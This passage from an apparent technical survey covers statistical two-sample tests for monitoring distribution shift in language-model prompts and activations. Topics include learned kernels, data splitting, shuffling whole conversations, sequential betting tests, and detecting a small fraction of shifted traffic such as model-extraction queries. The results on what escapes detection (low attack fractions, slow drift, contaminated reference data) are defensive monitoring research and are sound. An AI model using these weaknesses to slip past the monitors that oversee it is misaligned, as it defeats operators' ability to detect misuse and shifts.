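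The gains are largest for images, where convolutional networks already suit the data. On the four-column Higgs data, training a network improved little on training a bandwidth. Every method in the comparison used a training set, so it leaves out the natural alternative of applying an untrained kernel to all the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) addresses a related problem by labeling tests that choose their kernel on *n* extra samples as "oracle" methods, separate from classifier tests that train on half of their own data.

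### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell reference rows from target rows and then measures its accuracy on new rows. If *P* = *Q*, no classifier can beat chance on average, so an accuracy clearly above 0.5 is evidence of a shift.

This is a special case of a learned kernel. Let *f* be the classifier's score, which is positive when it assigns a row to the reference sample. Liu and colleagues define a kernel that equals ¼ if *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are both positive and 0 otherwise, and they show that

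$$\mathrm{MMD}=\left|\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12\right|$$

If the kernel is *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) instead, the MMD is the difference between the average scores of the two samples.

Accuracy counts a score of 0.01 the same as a score of 5, so it discards the classifier's confidence. For Gaussian scores and a small shift, an accuracy test needs about 1.57 (π/2) times as many test points as a comparison of average scores for the same power. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) proves that, for Gaussian data of moderate dimension, a test on the class probabilities from a linear classifier matches the power of Hotelling's test, which is optimal in that setting. A test on the same classifier's accuracy usually has less power.

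Keeping the scores also helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where average power across four datasets was 0.66 with scores and 0.55 with accuracy. But on the Higgs data with 5,000 points, power was only 0.45 with scores and 0.59 with accuracy, possibly because a few extreme scores can make an average very noisy. A rank-sum test, which *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) applies to classifier scores, avoids this problem by using only their order. When the scores are Gaussian, it needs only about 5% more points than a comparison of averages for the same power.

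A deep kernel test is more flexible than either classifier test because training fixes only the features. The MMD still depends on which function of those features best separates the test data, whereas a classifier test can only average a scoring function that training has already fixed.

### What half the data has to achieve

The earlier example, with a mean shift of one standard deviation and 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, shows how well training must work to be worthwhile. The untrained MMD test reaches a power of 0.8 with 459 points per sample. A tester could instead use half the points to learn a direction and the other half to compare the two samples' average positions along it.

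Let *a* be the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true shift δ. The test then measures a shift of *a*‖δ‖ with *n*/2 points per sample, so its power is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}-1.645\right)$$

To match the untrained test, *a* must be at least 0.23, which allows the learned direction to be up to 77 degrees off. Even that direction would be much better aligned than a random one, which typically has a cosine of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

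The simplest way to learn the direction is to subtract the two training means. The result contains δ plus noise in every coordinate, and its cosine is about

$$a\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4d\sigma^2/(n\lVert\delta\rVert^2)}}$$

For *n* = 459 this is 0.17, which is too low:

| Test | Power with 459 points per sample | Points per sample for a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained MMD on all the data | 0.80 | 459 |
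| Learned direction, average scores | 0.55 | about 650 |
| Learned direction, accuracy | 0.41 | about 820 |
| Known direction, all the data | 1.00 | 13 |

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analysed the accuracy test for linear classifiers with a known covariance matrix. They found that using accuracy increases the number of points needed by only a constant factor, so that number still grows as √*d*. Their formula implies a factor of about 2.5 for weak shifts, but they seem to use twice the correct variance for the error rate on the test half. Correcting this gives about 1.8, consistent with the table.

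A more sophisticated learner cannot close the gap in general. When the variances are equal, the earlier lower bound for shifts of unknown direction applies to every test, including one that trains a deep network on part of the data.

Learning helps when the learner's assumptions match the shift. Suppose the whole shift is in one coordinate, and the tester uses the training half to pick the coordinate with the largest difference. The test then needs only about 90 points per sample instead of 459. But under the same assumption, the tester could instead test every coordinate with a Bonferroni correction, which needs about 55 points and doesn't require splitting the data.

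### Dividing and reusing the data

In the mean-shift example, an even split is best because the signal depends on the product of the two parts' sizes. *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2021) finds that, for a likelihood-ratio method that splits its data, the best proportion for constructing confidence sets approaches one half as dimension grows.

The best proportion of points to train on varies between problems. On theoretical grounds, Liu and colleagues recommend training on a number of points of order (*N*√log *N*)^(3/4) out of *N*. Ignoring constants, that is about 37% of 1,000 points but only 14% of 100,000. In the experiments of *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, every point used for training was wasted when there was only one kernel to choose from. With six kernels, on some data, training on 10% of the points was too little and 80% was too much. The best proportion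 depends on the shift, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

With a single split, the result also depends on chance, since a different random split of the same prompts could turn an alarm into a pass. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) compares four ways to split data and rates the single split lowest for both power and reproducibility. One alternative is cross-fitting, which divides the data into several folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. In the mean-shift example, correctly calibrated cross-fitting with five folds would need about 510 points per sample instead of 650.

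Calibration is the difficult part. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* shows that cross-fitting is valid if the learner is stable, meaning roughly that changing one training point hardly changes what it learns. A direction learned in 4,096 dimensions can fail this condition. With two folds, each test projects the mean difference from one half onto the mean difference from the other, so the two tests give nearly the same number. Treating them as independent evidence would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 12%. A permutation test that retrains the learner on every shuffle avoids the problem but is practical only if the learner is fast.

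Methods that avoid the split altogether have costs of their own:

- **Correcting for the selection.** The corrected test in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* works only with combinations of preset kernels and estimates with a Gaussian null distribution, such as the linear-time MMD. That estimate needed about 203,000 points per sample in the earlier example. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* found splitting much more powerful in its own experiments.
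- **Learning as the test proceeds.** The martingale test of Chatterjee and Ramdas in effect learns a separating function from the earlier points, but the 770 points per sample it needs in the mean-shift example are more than the 650 for a single split.
- **Training on unlabelled test rows.** *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) explains why standard semi-supervised methods do badly here. Unlabelled rows are informative when two classes hardly overlap, but the samples in a shift test often overlap heavily.
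- **Training a network on everything.** In their study of manifold data, Wang and colleagues analyse a neural-network test without a split. Their bound on the probability of missing a shift depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates. For an intrinsic dimension of 20 and moderately smooth densities, however, halving the bound could take about 1,000 times as many points.

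### Small target windows

A monitor often has a large reference sample and only a few new inputs, so splitting the target window is especially costly. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LOTTERY*, therefore learn from the reference sample alone. They compute several scores for each input:

- its distance from the reference mean, adjusted for the covariance
- its average distance to its nearest reference points
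- how sparse its neighbourhood is compared with those of its neighbours
- its kernel similarity to selected reference points

The method standardises each score using a separate part of the reference sample, averages it over the target window and squares the average. The test statistic is a weighted sum of these squares. A score gets more weight if it varies little between batches of reference data but responds to small artificial changes in those batches. A permutation test on the target window and the unused reference rows sets the threshold.

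One of their experiments used activations from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The reference sample had 100 ordinary images, and the target window contained images with adversarial changes. The table gives the power at a level of 0.05:

| Images in the target window | Untrained MMD, median heuristic | Deep kernel | Classifier scores | *LOTTERY* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
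| 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

With small windows, the deep kernel performed clearly worse than the untrained test, presumably because it had so few target images to learn from. But on Blobs, with 4,000 reference points and 50 target points, the untrained test had a power of only 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the deep kernel and 0.82 for *LOTTERY*.

The method may be harder to apply to language models. The covariance-adjusted distance requires an inverse covariance matrix, which poses the same problem with 4,096 columns as whitening does. Three of the four types of score measure how unusual an input is, so they may respond weakly when only the mix of ordinary topics changes, and detection would then depend mainly on the similarities to reference points. The adversarial images were also easy to detect, since even the untrained test needed only 14.

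### Training on other data

The tester can keep the whole target window for the test by training the kernel or classifier on other data, such as data from an earlier shift. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* takes this approach, learning from related pairs of samples so that it needs very little training data from the new pair.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts from before and after an earlier shift of the same size as in the running example. The difference between the before and after means has a cosine of 0.33 with the true direction of the shift. If the same shift happens again, a test along the learned direction needs 114 new points per sample, compared with 459 for the untrained test. This advantage shrinks quickly as the angle between the old and new shifts grows, and it disappears beyond about 60 degrees. If the two shifts are perpendicular, the learned test has almost no power, however many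 prompts arrive.

Trained detectors often perform poorly on new kinds of text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) finds that detectors of machine-written text lose accuracy when the topic changes and lose much more on a different benchmark. Training on several benchmarks together did not fully solve the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that activation probes perform poorly on multi-turn conversations and long prompts. These results concern single inputs. Averaging scores over a window can make even a weak detector useful, but not if the new shift leaves its average score unchanged.

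Learned kernels exist for language-model activations. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) starts from RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to recognise the output of GPT-2. It takes 100 token vectors of 768 numbers from the last layer and trains a small network to reduce them to 300 features. Most of the learning therefore happens before the shift test begins, on much more data than a monitor would collect. This design suits detecting machine-written text, but a detector's features may not capture a change in what users ask about.

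A more cautious option is to use other data only to set the kernel's scale. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for text generators, compares real and generated texts by the MMD between their token activations. It sets the kernel's scale from median distances in a separate collection of real texts, then uses the same kernel for every generator. The MMD estimate stays unbiased, and the calibration uses none of the texts being compared. The kernel can neither adapt nor overfit to a particular shift.

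A tester who has a direction from an earlier shift can run two tests on the whole window, one along that direction and one with an untrained kernel, each at half the significance level. In the example above, detecting a repeat of the old shift takes about 145 points per sample instead of 114, and detecting a shift in a completely new direction takes about 520 instead of 459.

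## Setting the alarm and the sample size

For any representation and kernel, the tester has to decide what to shuffle, how often to test and how many prompts to collect. Shuffling the wrong thing can raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to 70% or more.

### From threshold to decision

A monitor can follow the same steps for every target window:

1. Choose the unit to shuffle. It should be the largest group of rows that depend on one another, such as a conversation or a user.
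2. Fix the layer, the kernel and the window size on older data.
3. Decide how many false alarms per month are tolerable, and divide by the number of tests per month to get the level α.
4. Run the permutation test, shuffling whole units, and raise the alarm if the p-value is below α.
5. After an alarm, find out what changed and whether it does any harm.

The last step can use the kernel scores again, by ranking prompts on their average similarity to the rest of the target window minus their average similarity to the reference sample. The highest-ranked prompts are the most typical of whatever is new, so they should be read first.

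The number of shuffles limits how low α can be. With 2,000 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, so a test with a lower α could never raise an alarm.

### Tokens of one conversation are not independent

The units that a permutation test shuffles must be interchangeable. Separate conversations with different users are nearly interchangeable, but tokens from the same conversation are not, because they share a topic, language and style.

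Suppose a sample has 100 conversations of 100 tokens each, and any two tokens from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3 in some coordinate. The variance of the sample mean is then larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)r=1+99\times 0.3=30.7$$

where *m* is the number of tokens per conversation and *r* is the correlation. The 10,000 tokens carry about as much information about the mean as 10,000 / 30.7 ≈ 326 independent tokens.

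Sampling more tokens from the same conversations barely increases the effective sample size. Twenty tokens per conversation are equivalent to 299 independent tokens, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 333. Spreading the same 10,000 tokens over 200 conversations gives the equivalent of 637. A tester with fixed storage should therefore keep a few tokens from each of many conversations.

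Shuffling single tokens ignores all this. In the example, the difference between two sample means has a standard deviation √30.7 ≈ 5.5 times as large as the shuffles imply. A two-sided test on one coordinate at the 0.05 level would raise a false alarm about 72% of the time. An MMD test on thousands of such coordinates would raise a false alarm almost every time.

### Shuffling whole conversations

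The remedy is to move all the tokens of a conversation together. The tester can define the similarity of two conversations *A* and *B* as the average kernel score over their tokens:

$$K(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}k(a,b)$$

This is itself a kernel, so the ordinary MMD permutation test works with conversations as its rows. The test weights all conversations equally, regardless of length. If some users hold many conversations, the same construction works with each user as a unit.

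Averaging each conversation into a single activation vector takes much less computation and, in the example above, loses nothing when comparing means. But the token-level version can also detect changes in how tokens vary within a conversation, which averaging removes.

### The wild bootstrap

Some data have no separate units to shuffle. Examples are one long document, or a stream of requests in which each resembles the last few. For such data Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, replace shuffling with random weights. With *n* rows in each sample, let

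$$h_{ij}=\big[k(x_i,x_j)-k(x_i,y_j)\big]+\big[k(y_i,y_j)-k(y_i,x_j)\big]$$

The average of *h_ij* over all *i* and *j* is the biased version of MMD². The wild bootstrap imitates its chance variation by computing

$$B=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}W_iW_j\,h_{ij}$$

many times, each time with a new series of random weights:

$$W_t=e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here each ε is an independent standard Gaussian. The weights average zero, which removes the effect of any real shift. They change slowly, so neighbouring rows get similar weights, which preserves the dependence between those rows. The length ℓ sets how slowly the weights change, with weights ℓ rows apart having a correlation of 0.37. The alarm threshold at a level of 0.05 is the value that 5% of the simulated *B*s exceed.

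Chwialkowski and colleagues compared the two methods on samples with no shift, at a significance level of 0.05. The Gibbs sampler in the table generates each point from the one before, so its points are strongly dependent on one another. The sounds were synthetic tones that drift slowly. The last column gives results for the version of the bootstrap that also handles samples of unequal size.

| Samples compared | False alarms, permutation | False alarms, wild bootstrap |
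|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Independent and Gibbs | 52.8% | 10.0% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs | 68.0% | 11.0% |
| Sounds, three sample sizes | 96.5% to 99.5% | 11.4% to 14.5% |

The wild bootstrap was a large improvement but still gave two to three times the intended number of false alarms. A variant for equal sample sizes did better, with false-alarm rates of 5.2% and 6.0% on the Gibbs data. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and the tester has to choose ℓ.

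The theory behind the wild bootstrap also requires dependence to fade as rows get further apart. Dependence may not fade within a conversation, since the first and last tokens often share a topic. When there are many conversations, shuffling whole conversations is safer, and the wild bootstrap is better reserved for data that form a single stream.

### ASK-NN

Nearest-neighbour tests do not require choosing a bandwidth. ASK-NN, by Zakharov and colleagues, finds the nearest neighbour of each reference row among all the rows of both samples and counts how often that neighbour is also a reference row. With 250 rows in each sample and no shift, the expected count is 250 × 249 / 499, or about 125. A much higher count suggests that the samples occupy different regions.

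In simulations with 250 rows per sample and up to 2,500 dimensions, MMD and Hotelling's test detected mean shifts best, and ASK-NN did clearly worse. When the variance of the target sample increased instead, ASK-NN did best and MMD came second. An older test that counts matching neighbours in both samples lost almost all its power.

The last result arises because, in high dimensions, if the target sample is more spread out, nearly every row in either sample has a reference row as its nearest neighbour. The number of rows whose nearest neighbour is from their own sample therefore rises from 125 to 250 in the reference sample and falls from 125 to 0 in the target sample, so the total barely changes.

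By the same argument, ASK-NN would miss a decrease in variance. If the target sample is less spread out than the reference sample, the nearest neighbours of the reference rows are nearly all target rows, so the count falls towards zero. ASK-NN raises an alarm only for high counts. The simulations included only increases in variance, but a sudden flood of near-identical automated prompts would reduce the variance, so a monitor should use both a lower and an upper threshold.

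The formula for ASK-NN's p-value assumes that the count is roughly Gaussian. On embeddings of scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4, the formula's false-alarm rate departed from the intended 5%. Shuffling the labels to compute the p-value instead brought the rate close to 5% and kept most of the power. Zakharov and colleagues suspect that dependence, uneven variance and high dimension caused the formula's error. Dependence seems unlikely here, because each text supplied one row and shuffling would not have corrected for dependence between rows.

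ASK-NN detected made-up responses from token activations with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.78 across three datasets and two older 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD. The lowest AUROCs are close to chance, and most differences between the two methods are within the reported error. The methods' scores only rank responses, so turning them into alarms with a known false-alarm rate would require a method that allows for dependence between tokens.

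### Testing every hour

A test that runs every hour at a level of 0.05 gives an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day. If the tests were independent, 71% of days would have at least one. Tests that share a reference sample are not independent, so their false alarms tend to cluster, but the average is still 1.2 a day.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the same point about probes that monitor AI agents. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent moments in a task, 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. The false-alarm rate has to be defined for the unit that someone must investigate, whether that is a task, a day or a month.

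A stricter level requires less extra data than one might expect. Averaging one false alarm a month over 720 hourly tests requires a level of 1/720, or about 0.0014. In the running example, where the mean moves by one standard deviation in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, the sample needed for a power of 0.8 rises from 459 to about 710 points. The tester also needs more than 720 shuffles per test.

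Another option is to calibrate the monitor as a whole. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of normal decisions and set their detectors' thresholds so that at most 5% of the *streams* would cause a false alarm. This accounts for overlapping windows and any dependence the simulation reproduces.

### Sequential tests

Repeated testing is a more serious problem when a tester keeps adding data to the same comparison and stops at the first low p-value. An ordinary test is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, but a sequential test stays valid even if the tester checks the result after every new prompt.

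Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, use an approach known as testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the samples differ:

1. From the data so far, choose a function *f* that tends to be higher on one sample than on the other, and a stake λ between 0 and 1.
2. Draw one new reference point *x* and one new target point *y*.
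3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)).
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a level of 0.05. Otherwise go back to the first step.

If nothing has shifted, *x* and *y* are interchangeable, so the bet is fair and the wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If there is a shift and the wealth grows by 10% per pair, it reaches 20 after 32 pairs.

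The stake determines how fast the wealth grows. A common strategy picks the stake that would have worked best on all past bets, including early ones made with a poor *f*. Xu and colleagues instead base the stake on how a bet on each past pair would have done with *f* learned from all the other pairs. With an added penalty for uncertainty, this method had more power than earlier strategies on a variety of kernel tests.

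High dimension slows this test, however. To keep the wealth from becoming negative, the method scales *f* so that no bet can lose more than the stake. In the running example, a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic then gains at most MMD/√2, or 0.0067, per pair on average. Even with the best possible *f*, reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least about 450 pairs on average. If the tester must learn *f* during the test, a rough calculation gives about 1,900 pairs, compared with 459 for a single test at a fixed size. Projecting the activations to a few dimensions first would make the bets larger and the test faster, provided the projection preserves the shift.

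In *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) use betting to compare two systems that receive the same inputs. For example, an operator might run a new model version silently alongside the old one and compare their responses to each request. The test checks whether the two responses have the same distribution given the request, so a change in the requests alone does not cause an alarm. An extension allows more general dependence over time.

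Betting tests are less suited to a shift that begins after months of normal traffic. The gambler may have lost money by then, and a gambler with a wealth of 0.1 needs a 200-fold gain to reach 20. Change-point methods look for the moment at which the distribution changed. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, 2025) proposes one that, after each new row, compares the most recent 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rows with everything before them. It uses random features to approximate the MMD and needs no window size or separate reference sample. After a million rows, it makes only 19 comparisons per new row.

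Change-point methods often state their false-alarm rate as an average run length, the mean time until a false alarm. For independent hourly tests at the 0.05 level, this is 20 hours. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun can set their method's threshold either for a chosen average run length or for a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

### Why a small shifted fraction is hard to detect

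So far the whole target window has come from the new distribution. More often, only a fraction ρ of it has. The effect on MMD² follows from one property of kernels. Let μ_P(*t*) be the average similarity between a point *t* and draws from *P*. MMD² is the squared length of the function μ_P − μ_Q, measured in the kernel's feature space. An average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so

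$$\mu_{(1-\rho)P+\rho Q}-\mu_P=(1-\rho)\mu_P+\rho\mu_Q-\mu_P=\rho\,(\mu_Q-\mu_P)$$

and squaring the length gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big((1-\rho)P+\rho Q,\;P\big)=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)$$

If a tenth of the window comes from the new distribution, MMD² is a hundredth of its value for a complete change. The noise under the null hypothesis shrinks as 1/*n*, so when it dominates, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to *n*ρ², where ρ is the shifted fraction. Halving ρ therefore requires about four times as many points. In the running example, a shift in a tenth of the window is about as hard to detect as a complete shift a tenth as long, which takes about 46,000 points per sample.

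A larger reference sample somewhat reduces the number of points needed in the target window. For samples of *m* and *n* points, the noise depends on 1/*m* + 1/*n*. If the reference sample is ten times the size of the target window, the window needs about 250 points instead of 459. An unlimited reference sample would lower this only to 230.

### Checking the rule on API traffic

The study of model extraction by Liu and colleagues provides a check on real text. On five pairings of attack and normal traffic, they varied the number of queries in a window:

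| Queries per window, *n* | Attack queries, ρ | *n*ρ² | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

On average, detection rises with *n*ρ², as the formula predicts, but it varies widely between attacks. In the main experiment, the test flagged every window with 5% attack queries on all fourteen pairings when the attacker used a fixed prompt template. It flagged only 4% of such windows when the attacker sent text derived from Wikipedia and the normal traffic consisted of reading-comprehension questions.

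The encoder mattered less than the type of attack. Across five sentence encoders, detection ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% at 5% and from 91.4% to 100% at 10%. False alarms stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%. One of the two encoders that detected the most at 5% also had the most false alarms, so part of its advantage may come from flagging windows more readily.

### A contaminated reference sample

The reference sample may already contain some of what the monitor is looking for. If a fraction *c* of it comes from *Q*, the same derivation gives an MMD² of (ρ − *c*)² MMD²(*P*, *Q*). Only the difference between the two fractions counts. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the reference data and recomputed the threshold each time:

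| Attack queries in the reference data | Clean windows flagged | Windows with 5% flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The results fit the formula closely. In each of the four cells where the fractions of attack queries differ by five percentage points, the test flagged 57% to 63% of windows, whether the reference data or the window had the higher fraction. Where the fractions are equal, it flagged almost no windows. So a monitor whose reference data contain 5% attack traffic raises alarms on most clean windows and passes nearly all windows that also contain 5%.

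A related problem is that the test can miss slow changes if the tester keeps updating the reference sample. Suppose a new kind of prompt gains one percentage point of traffic each week, and the monitor always compares this week with last week. Each comparison then covers a shift of only one point, and at that size the test above flagged 1.1% of windows, the same as with no shift. Keeping an old, trusted reference sample alongside the recent one makes slow changes visible.

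### Thresholds from past windows

Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of batches from normal traffic, computed MMD² for each pair and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, rather than using a permutation test. The main experiment had only 0.3% false alarms instead of the expected 5%, because they scored each new window by its average MMD² against 20 reference batches. An average varies less than the single-pair values used to set the threshold, so it rarely reaches that threshold.

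With no shift and batches of equal size, the variance of MMD² comes from comparisons within the reference batch, within the target window and between the two, in the proportions 2 : 2 : 4. Averaging over *L* independent reference batches divides the first and third parts by *L*, so the total falls from 8 to 2 + 6/*L*. For *L* = 20, the standard deviation is 54% of its value for a single reference-target pair, so a threshold set at 1.645 standard deviations for a single pair is 3.07 standard deviations for the average.

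| Reference batches averaged | Predicted false alarms | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The prediction assumes Gaussian scores and non-overlapping batches, and the measured rates appear to come from 700 windows each, so 0.3% means two false alarms. The drop after the first row is still clear. A tester who wants a true 5% level should also average over 20 batches when setting the threshold. The lower threshold would also detect more. On the five pairings, moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% from 74.4% to 83.6%, with 1.6% false alarms.

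Thresholds from past windows have an advantage over permutation when normal traffic varies from hour to hour. A permutation test flags the difference between a Monday morning and a Sunday night, which is a real shift but doesn't need an alarm. A threshold set by comparing real past windows with one another accounts for this variation. Random batches from a pooled history would leave it out, because each batch mixes the hours together.

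However, each past window counts as only one observation. Gao shows that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, requires at least 59 independent normal cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. With windows of 1,500 prompts, that means 88,500 prompts, and overlapping windows drawn from a smaller pool don't meet this requirement. Past data must also resemble future data. In one of Gao's experiments on AI agents, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks.

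### How to run a power study

The formulas above rest on idealised data, so a tester should measure the power of the actual monitor. This requires only normal data, some examples of plausible shifts and computing time:

1. Set aside normal conversations that played no part in choosing the layer, kernel or threshold. Keep all conversations from one user in the same part of the data.
2. Collect several known shifts, such as another language or templated prompts. Include at least one subtle shift.
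3. For each window size *n* and shifted fraction ρ, build a target window from ρ*n* shifted conversations and (1 − ρ)*n* normal ones.
4. Run the complete monitor on it, with the same preprocessing and threshold as in real use.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times with fresh draws, and record the share of runs that end in an alarm.
6. Include ρ = 0, which measures the false-alarm rate.
7. Plot detection against *n* for each ρ, and find the smallest ρ that the monitor detects 80% of the time.

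The table shows what the result might look like. It applies the power formula to a shift of four standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, with equal sample sizes and a level of 0.05:

| Points per sample | ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% | ρ = 25% | ρ = 50% | Smallest ρ with power 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17% |
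| 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |

Plotting the detection rate against *n*ρ² is a useful check, because the curves for different fractions should nearly coincide. If they don't, something other than chance may be limiting the test, such as a contaminated reference sample or a few users who dominate the shifted data.

Every result the monitor reports should include the smallest detectable fraction and the shift it refers to. An operator learns much more from "No alarm; the test would probably have caught a switch to French in 17% of prompts" than from a p-value of 0.4. The figure for French doesn't show how well the test would detect a change of topic, so the study needs to include several shifts.

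### What silence and alarms mean

In the table, a test with 3,000 points per sample has a power of 0.17 against a 5% shift. It raises no alarm 95% of the time when nothing has changed and 83% of the time when this shift is present, so getting no alarm is hardly any evidence against the shift. With a power of 0.8 against a shift, the test misses it only 20% of the time, so getting no alarm is informative, though only about shifts of that kind and size.

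An alarm can be too sensitive when samples are large. With a million points per sample, the test in the running example would detect a mean shift of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Real traffic is never exactly the same from one week to the next, so a test with enough data will nearly always reject the null hypothesis, and its p-value will mostly reflect the sample size.

The test by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing a tolerated difference. The tolerance can come from a pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable, such as two past weeks in which the model performed equally well. Permutation cannot set the threshold for such a test, because shuffling treats *P* and *Q* as interchangeable, and they may differ even under the null hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues instead use a Gaussian approximation, which requires independent rows. This test can also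 lack power, so a result below the threshold doesn't prove that the distance is within the tolerance.

A large distance does not necessarily mean harm, either. Saeed and colleagues found that distance from the reference data was an unreliable guide to a model's errors. It worked for requests with many possible intents but failed on an easy set of unfamiliar requests. It also failed on knowledge questions that resembled the reference data, which the models answered wrongly with high confidence. They therefore left distance out of the score used to decide when a model should decline to answer.

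A tester needs some labels to find out whether a shift matters. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% with a power of 0.8, the tester needs to check about 200 responses from before the shift and 200 from after it.
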